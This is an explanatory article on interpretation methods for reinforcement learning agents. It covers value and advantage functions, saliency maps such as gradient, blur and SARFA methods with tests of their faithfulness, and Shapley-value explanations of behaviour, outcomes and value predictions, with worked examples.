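# Interpretation methods built for reinforcement learning: explaining values, action preferences and reward-driven behaviour

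## What a reinforcement learning agent learns, and what there is to explain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring in as much reward as possible over time. It has produced programs that play Go and StarCraft, it has long been used in robotics, and developers of large language models use it to tune their systems to human preferences. Most of these agents store what they have learned in neural networks, and Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is why they need explaining. An engineer can watch everything such an agent does without knowing why it does it, and explainable reinforcement learning is the field that tries to explain its behaviour.

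Many of the field's methods came from work on classifiers, programs that assign a label to an input such as a photograph. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022) describe adapting these methods by treating the state as the input and the action as the label. This is convenient, but it leaves out that an agent's action changes what it will face next, that the reward for a good choice may come many steps later, and that training doesn't provide a list of correct actions. Explaining an action may therefore involve the future the agent was heading for, the rewards it trained on or its training history, as well as the current state.

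The usual mathematical model of reinforcement learning is the Markov decision process. At each time step the agent is in a state s and picks an action a. The environment, which is everything outside the agent, then returns a numerical reward r and moves to a new state. The agent's policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of picking action a in state s. Many agents see only part of the state, called an observation. For example, a robot in a maze may see only the nearest walls.

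Rewards that arrive later usually count for less. The return from a given moment is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks each reward once for every step of delay. A small grid in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) illustrates how much depends on γ. The agent moves up or down a column of cells and earns a reward of 1 on entering the goal at the bottom. With γ = 0, only the last step before the goal has any value. With γ = 1, moving up and moving down from the middle cell are both worth 1, since the agent can still reach the goal either way, and the values give no direction. With γ = 0.9 the value of moving down rises from 0.81 to 0.9 to 1 as the goal comes nearer, which favours the shortest path. The designer picks γ, just as the designer picks the reward function, so part of the explanation for any agent's conduct lies in choices that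 people made before training began.

### Values and advantages

The state value is the return to expect from state s if the agent follows its policy from there on:

V(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π]

Here E stands for the average over everything random in the policy and the environment. The action value fixes the first action and leaves the rest to the policy:

Q(s,a) = E[G | start in s, take a, then follow π]

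The advantage is the difference between the two:

Advantage(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average of the action values, weighted by how often the policy picks each action, so the advantages average to zero with the same weights.

Suppose an agent can choose between two actions in some state, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Action A gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Action B leads to rewards of 0, 0 and 2 over three steps, after which the episode ends.

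Q(A) = 1

Q(B) = 0 + 0.9 × 0 + 0.9² × 2 = 1.62

For a policy that always picks B, the state value is 1.62 and the advantage of A is 1 − 1.62 = −0.62. The advantage of B is 0, even though B is the better action, because the advantage compares an action with what the policy already does. If the policy tossed a fair coin instead, the state value would be 1.31 and the advantages would be −0.31 for A and +0.31 for B. The gap between the two actions is 0.62 in both cases. An explanation that reports an advantage therefore has to state the baseline policy, while the gap Q(B) − Q(A) compares the two actions directly.

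The preference for B also depends on γ. B is worth more than A only when 2γ² is greater than 1, which requires γ to be above roughly 0.71. At γ = 0.7, B is worth 0.98, so a return-maximising agent takes A, although the state and the rewards are the same as before.

Researchers define "advantage" in different ways. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the return that followed a step minus V(s). In a single episode, this is a noisy sample of the advantage defined above, and equals it only on average.

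### How agents learn values

An agent rarely has a model of its environment from which to compute these averages, so it estimates them from experience. The simplest way is to play an episode to the end and move the estimate for each state some way towards the return that followed. Temporal-difference learning does not wait that long. After a single step from s to a new state s′, the agent updates

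V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where η is the learning rate and the bracket is the temporal-difference error, the gap between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* compares this to a drive home from work. The driver expects a trip of 30 minutes, but after 25 minutes in a traffic jam thinks it will take another 25. If the driver learned only from outcomes, the original estimate would stand until the car reached home. A temporal-difference learner shifts it towards 50 minutes straight away.

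The drawback is that the agent bases its estimates on other estimates. Suppose that every estimate in the two-action example starts at zero, that the learning rate is 1, and that the agent tries B repeatedly. After the first episode, the agent has learned only that the last step gives a reward of 2. The second episode raises the estimate for the step before to 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the third raises the stored value of B to 1.62. During the first two episodes, B's stored value is 0, and an agent that had also tried A would rank A first. An explanation based on stored values describes the agent's estimates, which may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that temporal-difference learning can diverge with neural networks, so the estimates may stay wrong.

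A value estimate also depends on which policy it describes. Two classic algorithms, SARSA and Q-learning, differ only in how they value the next step. SARSA (state, action, reward, state, action) uses the action the agent will actually take next, so it learns the value of the policy being followed. Q-learning uses the best action available next, so it learns the value of the best policy, whatever the agent does in the meantime. Their estimates differ because agents explore during training, sometimes choosing actions at random.

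Suppose that after choosing B the agent makes a random wrong move one time in four at each of the two remaining steps, and that a wrong move ends the episode with no reward. SARSA's value for B then settles at 0.75² × 1.62, or about 0.91, while Q-learning's settles at 1.62. A is worth 1 in both cases, so A has the higher value under SARSA and B has the higher value under Q-learning. Both sets of values are correct for the policies they describe, so a reader who treats action values as the agent's reasons needs to know which policy they describe.

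Agents also differ in how they use values. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes a value for every action in a given state and picks the action with the highest. An actor-critic agent learns a policy, the actor, separately from a value estimate, the critic. In common versions the critic estimates only V(s), which is used during training to judge whether an action did better or worse than expected. The actor then raises the probability of the actions that did better. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), one of the most widely used algorithms, also trains its policy on advantage estimates. Actor and critic often share one network with two outputs, though *Reinforcement Learning* also cites an argument for separate networks because the two need different kinds of features.

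A DQN uses its estimated action values to choose an action. After training, an actor-critic agent can choose actions without its critic. A high value from the critic is therefore a clue to what shaped the policy, but explaining that value does not by itself explain the action. A critic that estimates only V(s) also does not estimate the value of the actions the agent did not take.

Action probabilities are a poor substitute for action values because they may not show how much better one action is than another. *Reinforcement Learning* works through two cases with two actions each, one with values of 9 and 1 and the other with values of 5.1 and 4.9. An agent that usually takes the higher-valued action, but chooses at random 10% of the time, takes that action with 95% probability in both cases. A softmax rule, under which probability grows smoothly with value, gives it a probability of almost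 100% in the first case and 55% in the second.

### What an explanation can be about

Rachum and colleagues separate the explanation target, what a person wants explained, from the explanation source, the material used to explain it. They pooled the papers from three earlier surveys of the field and sorted them by target. The questions in this table apply their five targets to the two-action example.

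| Target | Question | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the agent pick B at this step? | 105 |
| Trajectory (the run of one episode) | Which step of this episode decided the return? | 11 |
| Policy | By what general rule does the agent choose, here and in all other states? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the agent optimising: the payments, or something that tends to accompany them? | 3 |
| Learning process | How did the agent come to prefer B during training? | 17 |

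The counts total 328, and nine in ten fall under policy or action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, finds a similar imbalance, with 176 works on policies, about 90 on single actions and 13 on sequences. This is weak confirmation, because one of the three surveys that Rachum and colleagues pooled is a 2025 survey by Saulières.

The boundaries between the classes are also unclear. Saulières has no separate class for objectives or for learning. Rachum and colleagues classify a 2018 method by Dao and colleagues, which picks out the states that mattered most in training, as an explanation of learning, while Saulières classifies it as a policy summary. The small numbers for objectives and learning therefore depend partly on who classified the methods. Still, only a large undercount would change the overall pattern, and objectives and learning are the targets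 most specific to reinforcement learning.

The table has no row for some things that people want explained, such as value estimates and recurring habits. Shapley values, which divide credit for an output among the input features, can explain an action, an outcome or a value prediction, and these explanations may differ. For recurring habits, such as driving too close to the car in front, Rachum and colleagues propose a sixth target and a numerical "behaviour measure".

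Cheng and colleagues group methods differently, by whether they point to features of the input, critical states, training data or a readable model. These categories are closer to sources of explanation than to targets. A heat map of important pixels belongs under features whether it explains the actor's choice or the critic's estimate. Two heat maps of the same screen may therefore differ without either being wrong. Rachum and colleagues take up a wider complaint about explainable AI, that researchers propose methods without stating clearly what the methods explain, which makes it hard to run two of them on the same problem. Of 238 explainability papers that Saulières reviewed, only 55 compare their explanations with those of another method made for reinforcement learning.

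### Fact and foil

Even with the target settled, a "why" question is usually incomplete. Rachum and colleagues draw on the philosopher Peter Lipton and later work in psychology, according to which people who ask "why P?" nearly always mean "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil. Rachum and colleagues give the example of a barn that catches fire. "Because there was oxygen in it" is true but doesn't help the owner, who wants to know why this barn burned while the buildings around it, which also had oxygen, did not. Under Lipton's Difference Condition, a good answer must cite a cause that is present in the history of the fact and absent from the history of the foil, such as a lit cigarette thrown into the hay.

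For a reinforcement learning agent, the counterpart of the oxygen is "because it maximises its return". That would be equally true had the agent picked the other action. The useful answer changes with the foil:

- Why B rather than A? Because B leads to a payment of 2, which is still worth 1.62 after two steps of discounting, against 1 for A.
- Why B here, when the agent picks A in a similar state? Perhaps because the last payment there is only 1, which makes B worth 0.81.
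- Why B now, when the agent picked A early in training? Because it took several episodes for the value of the final payment to travel back to the first step.

All three answers explain the same choice. Rachum and colleagues write the first two kinds of contrast as differences in probability. The first subtracts the probability of the foil action from that of the chosen action, given the same observation. The second compares the probability of a single action under two different observations. Both differences measure how strong a preference is, but not where it came from. If a policy always picks B, the first difference is 1, even if B is only slightly better than A.

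### Explanations built in and explanations added afterwards

Explanations can also be intrinsic or post-hoc. An intrinsic explanation is part of the agent, whose policy is a small decision tree, a list of rules or a short equation that a person can read to see why the agent acts as it does. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training, for an agent that was not designed to be readable. Some post-hoc methods are model-agnostic, meaning they use only the agent's inputs and outputs. They apply to almost any agent but cannot examine its critic or internal features.

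Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that train a readable surrogate to imitate an opaque policy. A directly learned policy is itself the explanation, so the two cannot differ, but it tends to perform worse. Milani and colleagues describe a method that trains a "soft" decision tree with gradual thresholds and then converts it into an ordinary yes-or-no tree, and the conversion loses some of the agent's skill.

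Using a surrogate preserves the original agent's skill, but the explanation may not be faithful, meaning that it may not closely match what determines the agent's output. The surrogate only approximates the agent, and because it learns from states the agent visited during demonstrations, it may be wrong in new situations. The risk is greater for systems that learn to produce verbal reasons from explanations written by people. Milani and colleagues warn that these reasons can be plausible without being valid, and that they may increase trust in the agent without justifying it.

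Reward decomposition is partly built into the agent and partly applied after training. The designer splits the reward into named types before training, and the agent learns a separate action value for each. These learned values are then used to compare two actions.

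## Saliency maps applied to policies and value functions

Researchers borrowed saliency maps from image classification. A saliency map is a heat map laid over the input, highlighting the parts that most affect the network's output. With a classifier, a person can check the map against the picture. If the label is "dog" but the map highlights a watermark in the corner, the person can tell that the network has learned the wrong thing because they can see where the dog is.

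Saliency maps for an agent playing a video game can't be checked this way, because there is no list of correct actions. Some researchers instead compare the maps with where people look. Saulières describes a 2021 study in which an agent's maps came to resemble human gaze as training went on. The resemblance is reassuring, but an agent may also play well in a way that no person would.

Delayed rewards add to the difficulty because the current screen may show no sign of the reward that makes an action worthwhile. Maps from two agents' own games are also hard to compare because they cover different screens, and an edited screen may be unlike anything the agent saw in training. A map also depends on which of the agent's outputs it explains. For example, the displayed score may help the agent predict the return but not decide which way to steer.

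### Gradients of the value and the advantage

The simplest saliency maps use the gradient, which measures how much an output would change if one pixel changed very slightly. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to a DQN whose upper layers divide into two streams. One stream outputs a single number for the state, V(s), and the other outputs a number for every action, A(s,a). The network combines them into action values:

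Q(s,a) = V(s) + [A(s,a) − average of A(s,a′) over all actions a′]

Each stream has its own map, with one entry for every input pixel:

value map = |∇ₛV(s)|

advantage map = |∇ₛA(s,a*)|

Here ∇ₛ is the gradient with respect to the input, and a* is the action with the highest output from the advantage stream.

In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the score and the road, especially the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map was faint when the road ahead was clear and highlighted the car in front when a collision was close. This makes sense because steering matters most when the car might hit another. However, this interpretation is based on two moments in one game, and Wang and colleagues did not test it by moving the cars.

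A single map of Q could hide the reasons for a choice because the differences between action values can be small compared with the values themselves. In another game, Seaquest, state values averaged about 15 after training with a DQN variant, while the gap between the best and second-best action averaged about 0.04. A pixel that raises every action value by 0.15, or 1% of the state value, moves them by almost four times that gap without affecting the choice.

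The names of the streams can be misleading. Averaging the formula over the actions makes the bracket vanish, so the value stream outputs the plain average of the action values, whereas V(s) as defined earlier is an average weighted by the policy. The advantage stream can also add the same amount to all its outputs, which the subtraction then cancels. A gradient map of its raw output may therefore highlight pixels that have no effect on any action value.

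### Blurring parts of the screen

The tiny changes that gradients measure need not correspond to any screen the game could show, and the resulting maps are often hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, instead removed information from one small area at a time and measured how far the outputs moved. Their actor-critic agents had a recurrent memory, which carries information from earlier frames forward. For position (i,j) in the current frame I, the edited frame is

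I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

where B is a blurred copy of the frame, M is a mask that peaks at (i,j) and fades around it, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. In Pong, this smears the ball so that its exact position is uncertain. The scores for that position are

actor: S(i,j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

critic: S(i,j) = ½ [V(I) − V(I′)]²

where u is the list of raw action scores that the actor's softmax turns into probabilities. Repeating this at every fifth pixel gives two maps of the same frame. Because both formulas square the change, the maps do not show whether an area raised or lowered the output.

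The actor's and critic's maps often differed. In Space Invaders, the actor's map highlighted an alien as the agent began to aim at it, and the critic's map highlighted it once the agent had fired and a reward was due. In Breakout, where the ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the critic's map highlighted the far left of the wall within 20 frames and kept highlighting it for another 70 while the agent dug a tunnel there.

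In Pong, the map showed the agent's own paddle and very little else, not even the ball, as the agent lined up a shot that its opponent could not return. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent. Another possible explanation is that the agent relied on its memory of where the ball had been, since the blur affects only the current frame.

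Greydanus and colleagues also tested whether saliency maps could reveal a cue they had planted. They encoded an expert agent's preferred move as a few pixels at the top of each screen and trained new agents to imitate the expert. Control agents saw random values in the same pixels. Both groups matched or exceeded human scores and looked alike in play, but the maps clearly distinguished the agents that relied on the hints from the controls. Of 31 students who watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 48% at first thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy and 36% chose the control. After seeing the maps, 26% chose the hint-reading agent and 58% chose the control. The maps can evidently expose a planted cue, but these agents learned by imitation, with a correct action for every screen, so the test was close to classification.

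### Scoring features by their effect on the chosen action

The actor's score in this method sums changes across all actions, so an area can be highlighted because it matters to actions the agent did not take. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma et al., 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which the engine Stockfish moves a white bishop to trap a rook and a queen. Removing White's own queen changes the value of every move, so earlier methods highlight that queen, although it has no part in the trap. The paper's alternative, SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), removes a feature f, such as a chess piece, to turn state s into s′, then takes two measurements.

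Specificity is the fall in the chosen action's share of a softmax over the action values. With â as the chosen action:

P(s,â) = exp Q(s,â) / Σₐ exp Q(s,a)

Δp = P(s,â) − P(s′,â)

Relevance depends on how little the removal disturbs the other actions relative to one another. A softmax over every action except â gives a distribution P_rem. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ, measures how far P_rem moves:

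D = KL(P_rem(s′) ‖ P_rem(s))

K = 1 / (1 + D)

The saliency of the feature is the harmonic mean of the two:

S[f] = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose three actions have values of 2, 1 and 0, so the agent takes the first. The table compares SARFA with a simpler score, the fall in the chosen action's value.

| Values after removing the feature | Fall in chosen action's value | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
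| 1, 0, −1 (all fall) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 (only the chosen action falls) | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2, 1, 2 (an alternative improves) | 0 | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.36 |

SARFA ignores a feature that shifts all the values equally, like the white queen. Puri and colleagues also intend it to give a low score to a feature whose removal mainly improves another action, but in this example the relevance term barely lowers the score. It is debatable whether such a feature should score low, because a feature that made the third action worse helps explain why the agent took the first action instead. SARFA scores also depend on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best action unchanged but changes the softmax, and therefore the map.

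Puri and colleagues tested whether the maps help people by giving 15 chess puzzles to 40 players with Elo ratings between 1600 and 2000. Each puzzle came with no map or with a map made by SARFA, the blur method's scoring rule, or a 2018 method by Iyer and colleagues based on the drop in the chosen action's value.

| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
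| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

SARFA's maps raised players' accuracy by about 16 percentage points, while players did worse with either of the other maps than with none. The paper gives no measure of spread, so it is unclear how reliable these differences are. In a separate comparison on 100 puzzles, SARFA's scores picked out the pieces that three experts had marked as important with an area under the curve of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both results concern usefulness to people, and a map could do well on them by highlighting the pieces that matter in the position, even if other pieces had more effect on Stockfish's output. The tests also used Stockfish, a search program with a heuristic evaluation, rather than an agent trained by reinforcement learning.

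Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, came closer to measuring faithfulness. They started from a fully obscured screen, uncovered the pixels in order of saliency, and recorded how quickly a DQN's output for its original action recovered. They used Q to test how well a map captured the state value, and they used the advantage to test how well it captured the action. With black as the covering, SARFA did best on the advantage in three of four games, but maps made by blacking out patches did much better on Q in Pac-Man and Frostbite.

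These rankings did not hold when Huber and colleagues covered the screen with random noise. In Frostbite and Space Invaders, randomly generated maps then scored better than every method on the advantage. SARFA and patch covering recovered when they made their maps with a matching kind of disturbance, but then did poorly when the test covered the screen with black. A map therefore shows sensitivity to one way of removing information, and may look different with another.

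They also found a fault in the blur method. Its maps changed less than those of similar methods when they randomised the network's output layer, which determines the action. Scoring only the chosen action largely fixed this.

### Testing the claims people draw from the maps

Even a faithful saliency map needs interpretation, and *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) examined how often researchers had tested their interpretations. It surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims, in 11 of them, that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent. All 46 treated the highlighted area as the agent's focus, and 40 also explained its behaviour. Only three claims came with an experiment. The untested claims include the readings of Enduro and Pong described above, and one that a Seaquest agent had mistaken a diver for an enemy, which it is hard to think of an observation to refute.

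Blurring a screen can produce an image that the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues instead changed the game's internal state using Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games that lets researchers edit object positions and other variables, then draws the resulting screen. They wrote each claim as a chain from the highlighted object, to what the agent had supposedly learned, to the behaviour this produced. They tested three such chains on agents trained with A2C, an actor-critic algorithm, using gradient, blur and object-based maps.

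Saliency maps of a Breakout agent highlighted a partly finished tunnel, which was taken as evidence that the agent learns to recognise tunnels and aim the ball at them. Atrey and colleagues tested this by sliding the whole brick pattern sideways. If the agent recognised tunnels, the highlight should have moved with the tunnel at about the same strength. Instead it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right. Moving the ball and paddle to the far left as well did not restore the saliency pattern. The highlight depended on location, so the original map was poor evidence of a general skill at tunnelling. The test measured changes in saliency, not how often the agent sent the ball towards the shifted tunnel.

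In Amidar, a maze game like Pac-Man, the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. Atrey and colleagues altered the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at similar intervals, freezing it, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. If saliency reflected how the score guided the agent, it should have changed when the agent's play changed. The agent earned different amounts of reward under the four alterations, usually because it died early in some of them, but the saliency of the score stayed close to its normal pattern. Across the three types of saliency map, no correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency exceeded 0.29.

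The third claim also concerned Amidar, where enemies seemed more salient when they were near the player, which suggested that the agent had learned to spot and avoid them. Over 1,000 frames, the object-based maps showed no consistent relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency. Atrey and colleagues then moved enemies nearer and farther away, expecting saliency to rise as they approached, but correlations stayed between −0.06 and 0.04. The blur maps showed a weak relation in the expected direction during normal play, with correlations from −0.19 to −0.32, but it mostly disappeared when the researchers moved the enemies. The pattern was therefore weak at best, and distance did not appear to cause it.

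The experiments are mainly evidence against using a highlighted area to explain what the agent has learned. They cover two games and one training algorithm, so they do not show how often such explanations fail. They also do not show that the maps highlight the wrong pixels. Changing the Amidar score did affect play, which is consistent with a map that highlights the score.

### Using maps to form hypotheses

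Atrey and colleagues still consider saliency maps useful for finding hypotheses that researchers then test by other means. For example, Greydanus and colleagues noticed that the maps of weak Ms. Pac-Man agents did not highlight the ghosts, so they checked the reward function and found that it did not penalise being caught. Annasamy and Sycara (2019), who made two of the three tested claims in the survey, suspected from their visualisations that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions. They placed an extra pellet next to a path from training, and the agent carried on without collecting it.

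Experiments can also show that a reassuring saliency map is misleading. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) includes maps of a DQN agent playing Pong that highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would expect of a sensible player. Yet when the researchers hid the opponent, the agent could not return the ball. The opponent's paddle follows the ball, so its position is a good substitute for the ball's. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) treats this as a case of shortcut learning, in which an agent relies on a coincidental correlation in its training environment. According to *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (2025), performance also drops if the opponent merely stops moving while the ball is heading towards the agent. The maps showed that the opponent mattered, but not whether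 the agent could play using the ball alone. Puri and colleagues acknowledge a related limit of SARFA, which removes features one at a time and ignores correlations between them. Shapley values address this by averaging over many combinations of features.

In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up saliency over whole objects, such as the ball or the bricks, and track each object's share throughout training. They use the same 50 labelled screens for every agent in a given game, so a change in the shares comes from the agent and not from the screens it visits. Their main saliency method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output's score back through the network in proportion to each unit's contribution.

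In Breakout, bricks ended up with about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN or QR-DQN, a variant that learns a distribution of returns, and about 20% in agents trained with A2C or PPO. When Beylier and colleagues recoloured the bricks, DQN and QR-DQN agents lost almost all their reward at some stages of training, while A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before. Recolouring the score and the wall above the bricks, which covers a similar number of pixels, affected none of the agents.

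They also traced part of the difference to the replay buffer, the store of past experience on which DQN trains. DQN agents trained with smaller buffers had less saliency on the bricks and were more resistant to the colour change, although the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. This is stronger evidence than a saliency map alone, because the share of saliency on the bricks matches the results of the colour change, a separate test, and both vary with buffer size.

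Beylier and colleagues used a version of Pong with two balls to test how saliency relates to rewards. When the second ball earned nothing, most of the saliency on the balls fell on the first, but some stayed on the second. When hitting the second ball also earned a reward, the second ball received the larger share. In 100 trials where an agent could reach only one of the balls, agents most often went for the one with more saliency. Agents trained with the unrewarded ball still sometimes played it, which would not have been clear from their scores alone.

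In another of their experiments, a simulated arm learned to press coloured buttons and relied more on its sense of joint position than on vision, possibly because it had memorised where the buttons were. Agents trained with moving buttons had more saliency on the buttons (p = 0.009), as this explanation predicts. But this result is harder to interpret because those agents mostly did not learn the task. They scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for agents with fixed buttons.

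Three other saliency methods reproduced the main Breakout and Pong patterns, but they placed more than 60% of the saliency in two-ball Pong on the background. The approach also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as an object. Beylier and colleagues note that such labels can miss relations such as distance and speed, so such a profile would not show whether an Amidar agent reacts to how close an enemy is.

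## Shapley values for actions, outcomes and value predictions

Suppose a car could work out where to turn from either the direction or the distance on a road sign. A method that removes one feature at a time, such as SARFA, would score both at zero, because hiding either one alone changes nothing. But if both were hidden, the car would have to guess. Shapley values account for this by testing each feature with every possible set of the others.

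Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. A characteristic function v gives the payoff v(C) that any group C of players would achieve without the rest. If the players join one at a time in a random order, a player's Shapley value is the average change in the payoff when that player joins:

φᵢ = Σ_C w(C) × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)]

w(C) = |C|! × (n − |C| − 1)! / n!

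Here n is the number of players, the sum runs over every group C that leaves out player i, and |C| is the size of the group. The weight w(C) is the fraction of all orders of the players in which exactly those in C join before i.

*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament with 100 members. Parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. Any two parties can pass a vote together and none can do so alone, so the second party to join always makes the difference. Each party comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3, although C has only two seats.

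To explain an agent, the features of a state take the place of the players, and the output to be explained takes the place of the payoff. Shapley values satisfy four axioms of fair division:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to v(all features) − v(no features).
- **Linearity:** if a game is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of their credits.
- **Symmetry:** two features that always change the payoff by the same amount get the same credit.
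- **Nullity:** a feature that never changes the payoff gets no credit.

Shapley proved that no other division satisfies all four. Beechey and colleagues describe nullity as a consequence of the other three, but an equal split among all the features satisfies those three and still gives credit to a feature that does nothing. The axioms determine how to divide the credit once v is defined, but not how to define v, and most disagreements about using Shapley values for agents concern that choice.

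### Acting on part of a state

A trained policy takes a complete state as input, so it does not define how the agent would act given only some of the features. One solution is to train a new agent on each subset of features, but that agent solves a different problem and may behave differently from the original. Another is to replace unknown features with a placeholder, but a policy that was not trained with the placeholder may respond to it arbitrarily. The usual approach is to average the policy's output over possible values of the unknown features, and there are two common rules for doing so.

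The conditional rule averages over the states the agent visits that match the known features. The marginal rule keeps the known features and fills in the others from states drawn at random, whether or not the combination makes sense. For an output f, a state s and known features s_C, the two rules are:

conditional: v(C) = E[f(S) | S_C = s_C]

marginal: v(C) = E[f(s_C, S_rest)]

Suppose a car's route has two junctions, one with a sign reading "right, 10 miles" and the other with a sign reading "left, 2 miles". The marginal rule may combine "right" with "2 miles", a sign that does not exist on the route, and the policy's response to it may be meaningless. The conditional rule never creates such combinations, but it can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. If the policy uses only the direction, the marginal rule gives the direction all the credit for a right turn, whereas the conditional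 rule splits the credit equally between direction and distance, because the distance also identifies the junction and so predicts the turn.

The 2025 paper mainly uses the conditional rule. Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all policies that depend only on the known features, the conditional average is closest to the original policy in mean squared error. They also argue that neural networks rarely ignore an input completely. The choice of rule still depends on the question, and credit based on the conditional rule could mislead an engineer who wants to know whether a broken distance display would change the car's route.

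### Three games for one agent

Before 2023, several researchers had applied SHAP, a popular software package for Shapley values that uses the marginal rule, to agents' policies and value functions. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) objected in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* that nobody had worked out what the resulting credits meant. They proposed a framework called SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning), which the 2025 paper extends into three separate games.

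The behaviour game explains the probability of an action. With only the features in C known, this becomes

π_C(a|s) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s_C) π(a|s′)

where p(s′|s_C) is the probability that an agent following its policy is in state s′, given that it observes s_C. The game uses probabilities because averaging the actions themselves makes no sense when they are separate options. If 0 means left, 1 means brake and 2 means right, the average of left and right is brake. For continuous actions, such as the force a motor applies, the game explains the average action instead.

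The outcome game explains the return the agent actually gets:

V_C(s) = E[G | start in s, follow π_C in s and π in every other state]

The prediction game explains an estimate of the return, V̂(s), which may come from the agent's critic or from an outside observer:

V̂_C(s) = Σ_s′ p(s′|s_C) V̂(s′)

The outcome game hides features only in the state being explained. If every sign on the car's route were hidden, the car might take a wrong turn at the second junction, and the sign at the first junction would get credit for preventing that mistake. Because features are hidden in only one state, any difference in return comes from how the agent acts there, including on later visits. The 2023 paper also has a global version, which hides features in every state and so measures their importance to the whole task. In a five-cell grid, the horizontal coordinate had a global credit of 1.43 and the vertical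 coordinate 0.64.

Outcome credit can be negative, because partial information may lead the agent to act worse than it would with none. In one cell of a similar grid, the best move is north. An agent that knows neither coordinate usually goes north and earns an average return of 6.83. If it knows only the vertical coordinate, it is more likely to go east, and its average return falls to 6.5. If it knows the horizontal coordinate, it can find the best move, which earns 7. The formula gives the horizontal coordinate a credit of 0.33 and the vertical one −0.17.

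### One road sign, three sets of credits

The road-sign example in the 2025 paper shows how much the three games can differ. Each move costs 1, reaching the destination earns 10, and there is no discounting. The car turns right at the first junction and left at the second. Turning left at the first junction leads to an equally short route, but turning right at the second takes the car off the map and ends the episode. The car visits each junction equally often, so when neither feature is known, it turns each way half the time.

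| Explained quantity | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Credit for each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First junction: probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| First junction: outcome | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| First junction: predicted value | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| Second junction: probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Second junction: outcome | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
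| Second junction: predicted value | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

With two features there are only two orders, so the credit for the direction in the first row is

½ × (1 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 1) = 0.25

If the direction comes first, it raises the probability from 0.5 to 1. If the distance comes first, the direction adds nothing.

At the first junction, the sign explains why the car turned right, but it has no effect on the return because both turns are equally good. The sign gets negative credit for the predicted value because the first junction is further from the destination, so its value of 8 is below the average of 8.5. This negative credit does not mean that the sign misleads the car or discourages it from turning right. At the second junction, the sign has a large effect on the return, since guessing would give an average of only 4.

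The behaviour credits also have a built-in foil, the agent's average behaviour. They explain why the car is more likely to turn right in this state than on average across the states it visits, so an agent that takes the same action everywhere has no behaviour credit to divide.

The same feature can have credits of opposite signs for different quantities. In a small version of the code-breaking game Mastermind, the code has two letters, each A or B, and every wrong guess gives a reward of -1. After guessing AA, an agent learns that one letter is correct and in the right place, which leaves AB and BA as possible codes. This clue has positive credit for the next guess and its outcome, because it narrows the options. It has negative credit for the predicted return, because a clue of zero correct letters would have left only one possible code.

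### Reading value credits as reasons

The Shapley values of a value function don't necessarily show why an agent acts as it does. Suppose an agent plays tic-tac-toe perfectly against an opponent that never makes a mistake. Every game ends in a draw, so every state has a value of zero, and every feature's Shapley value is also zero. This is true even in a position where the agent must block the opponent's line or lose, so the Shapley values don't identify the squares that make the block necessary.

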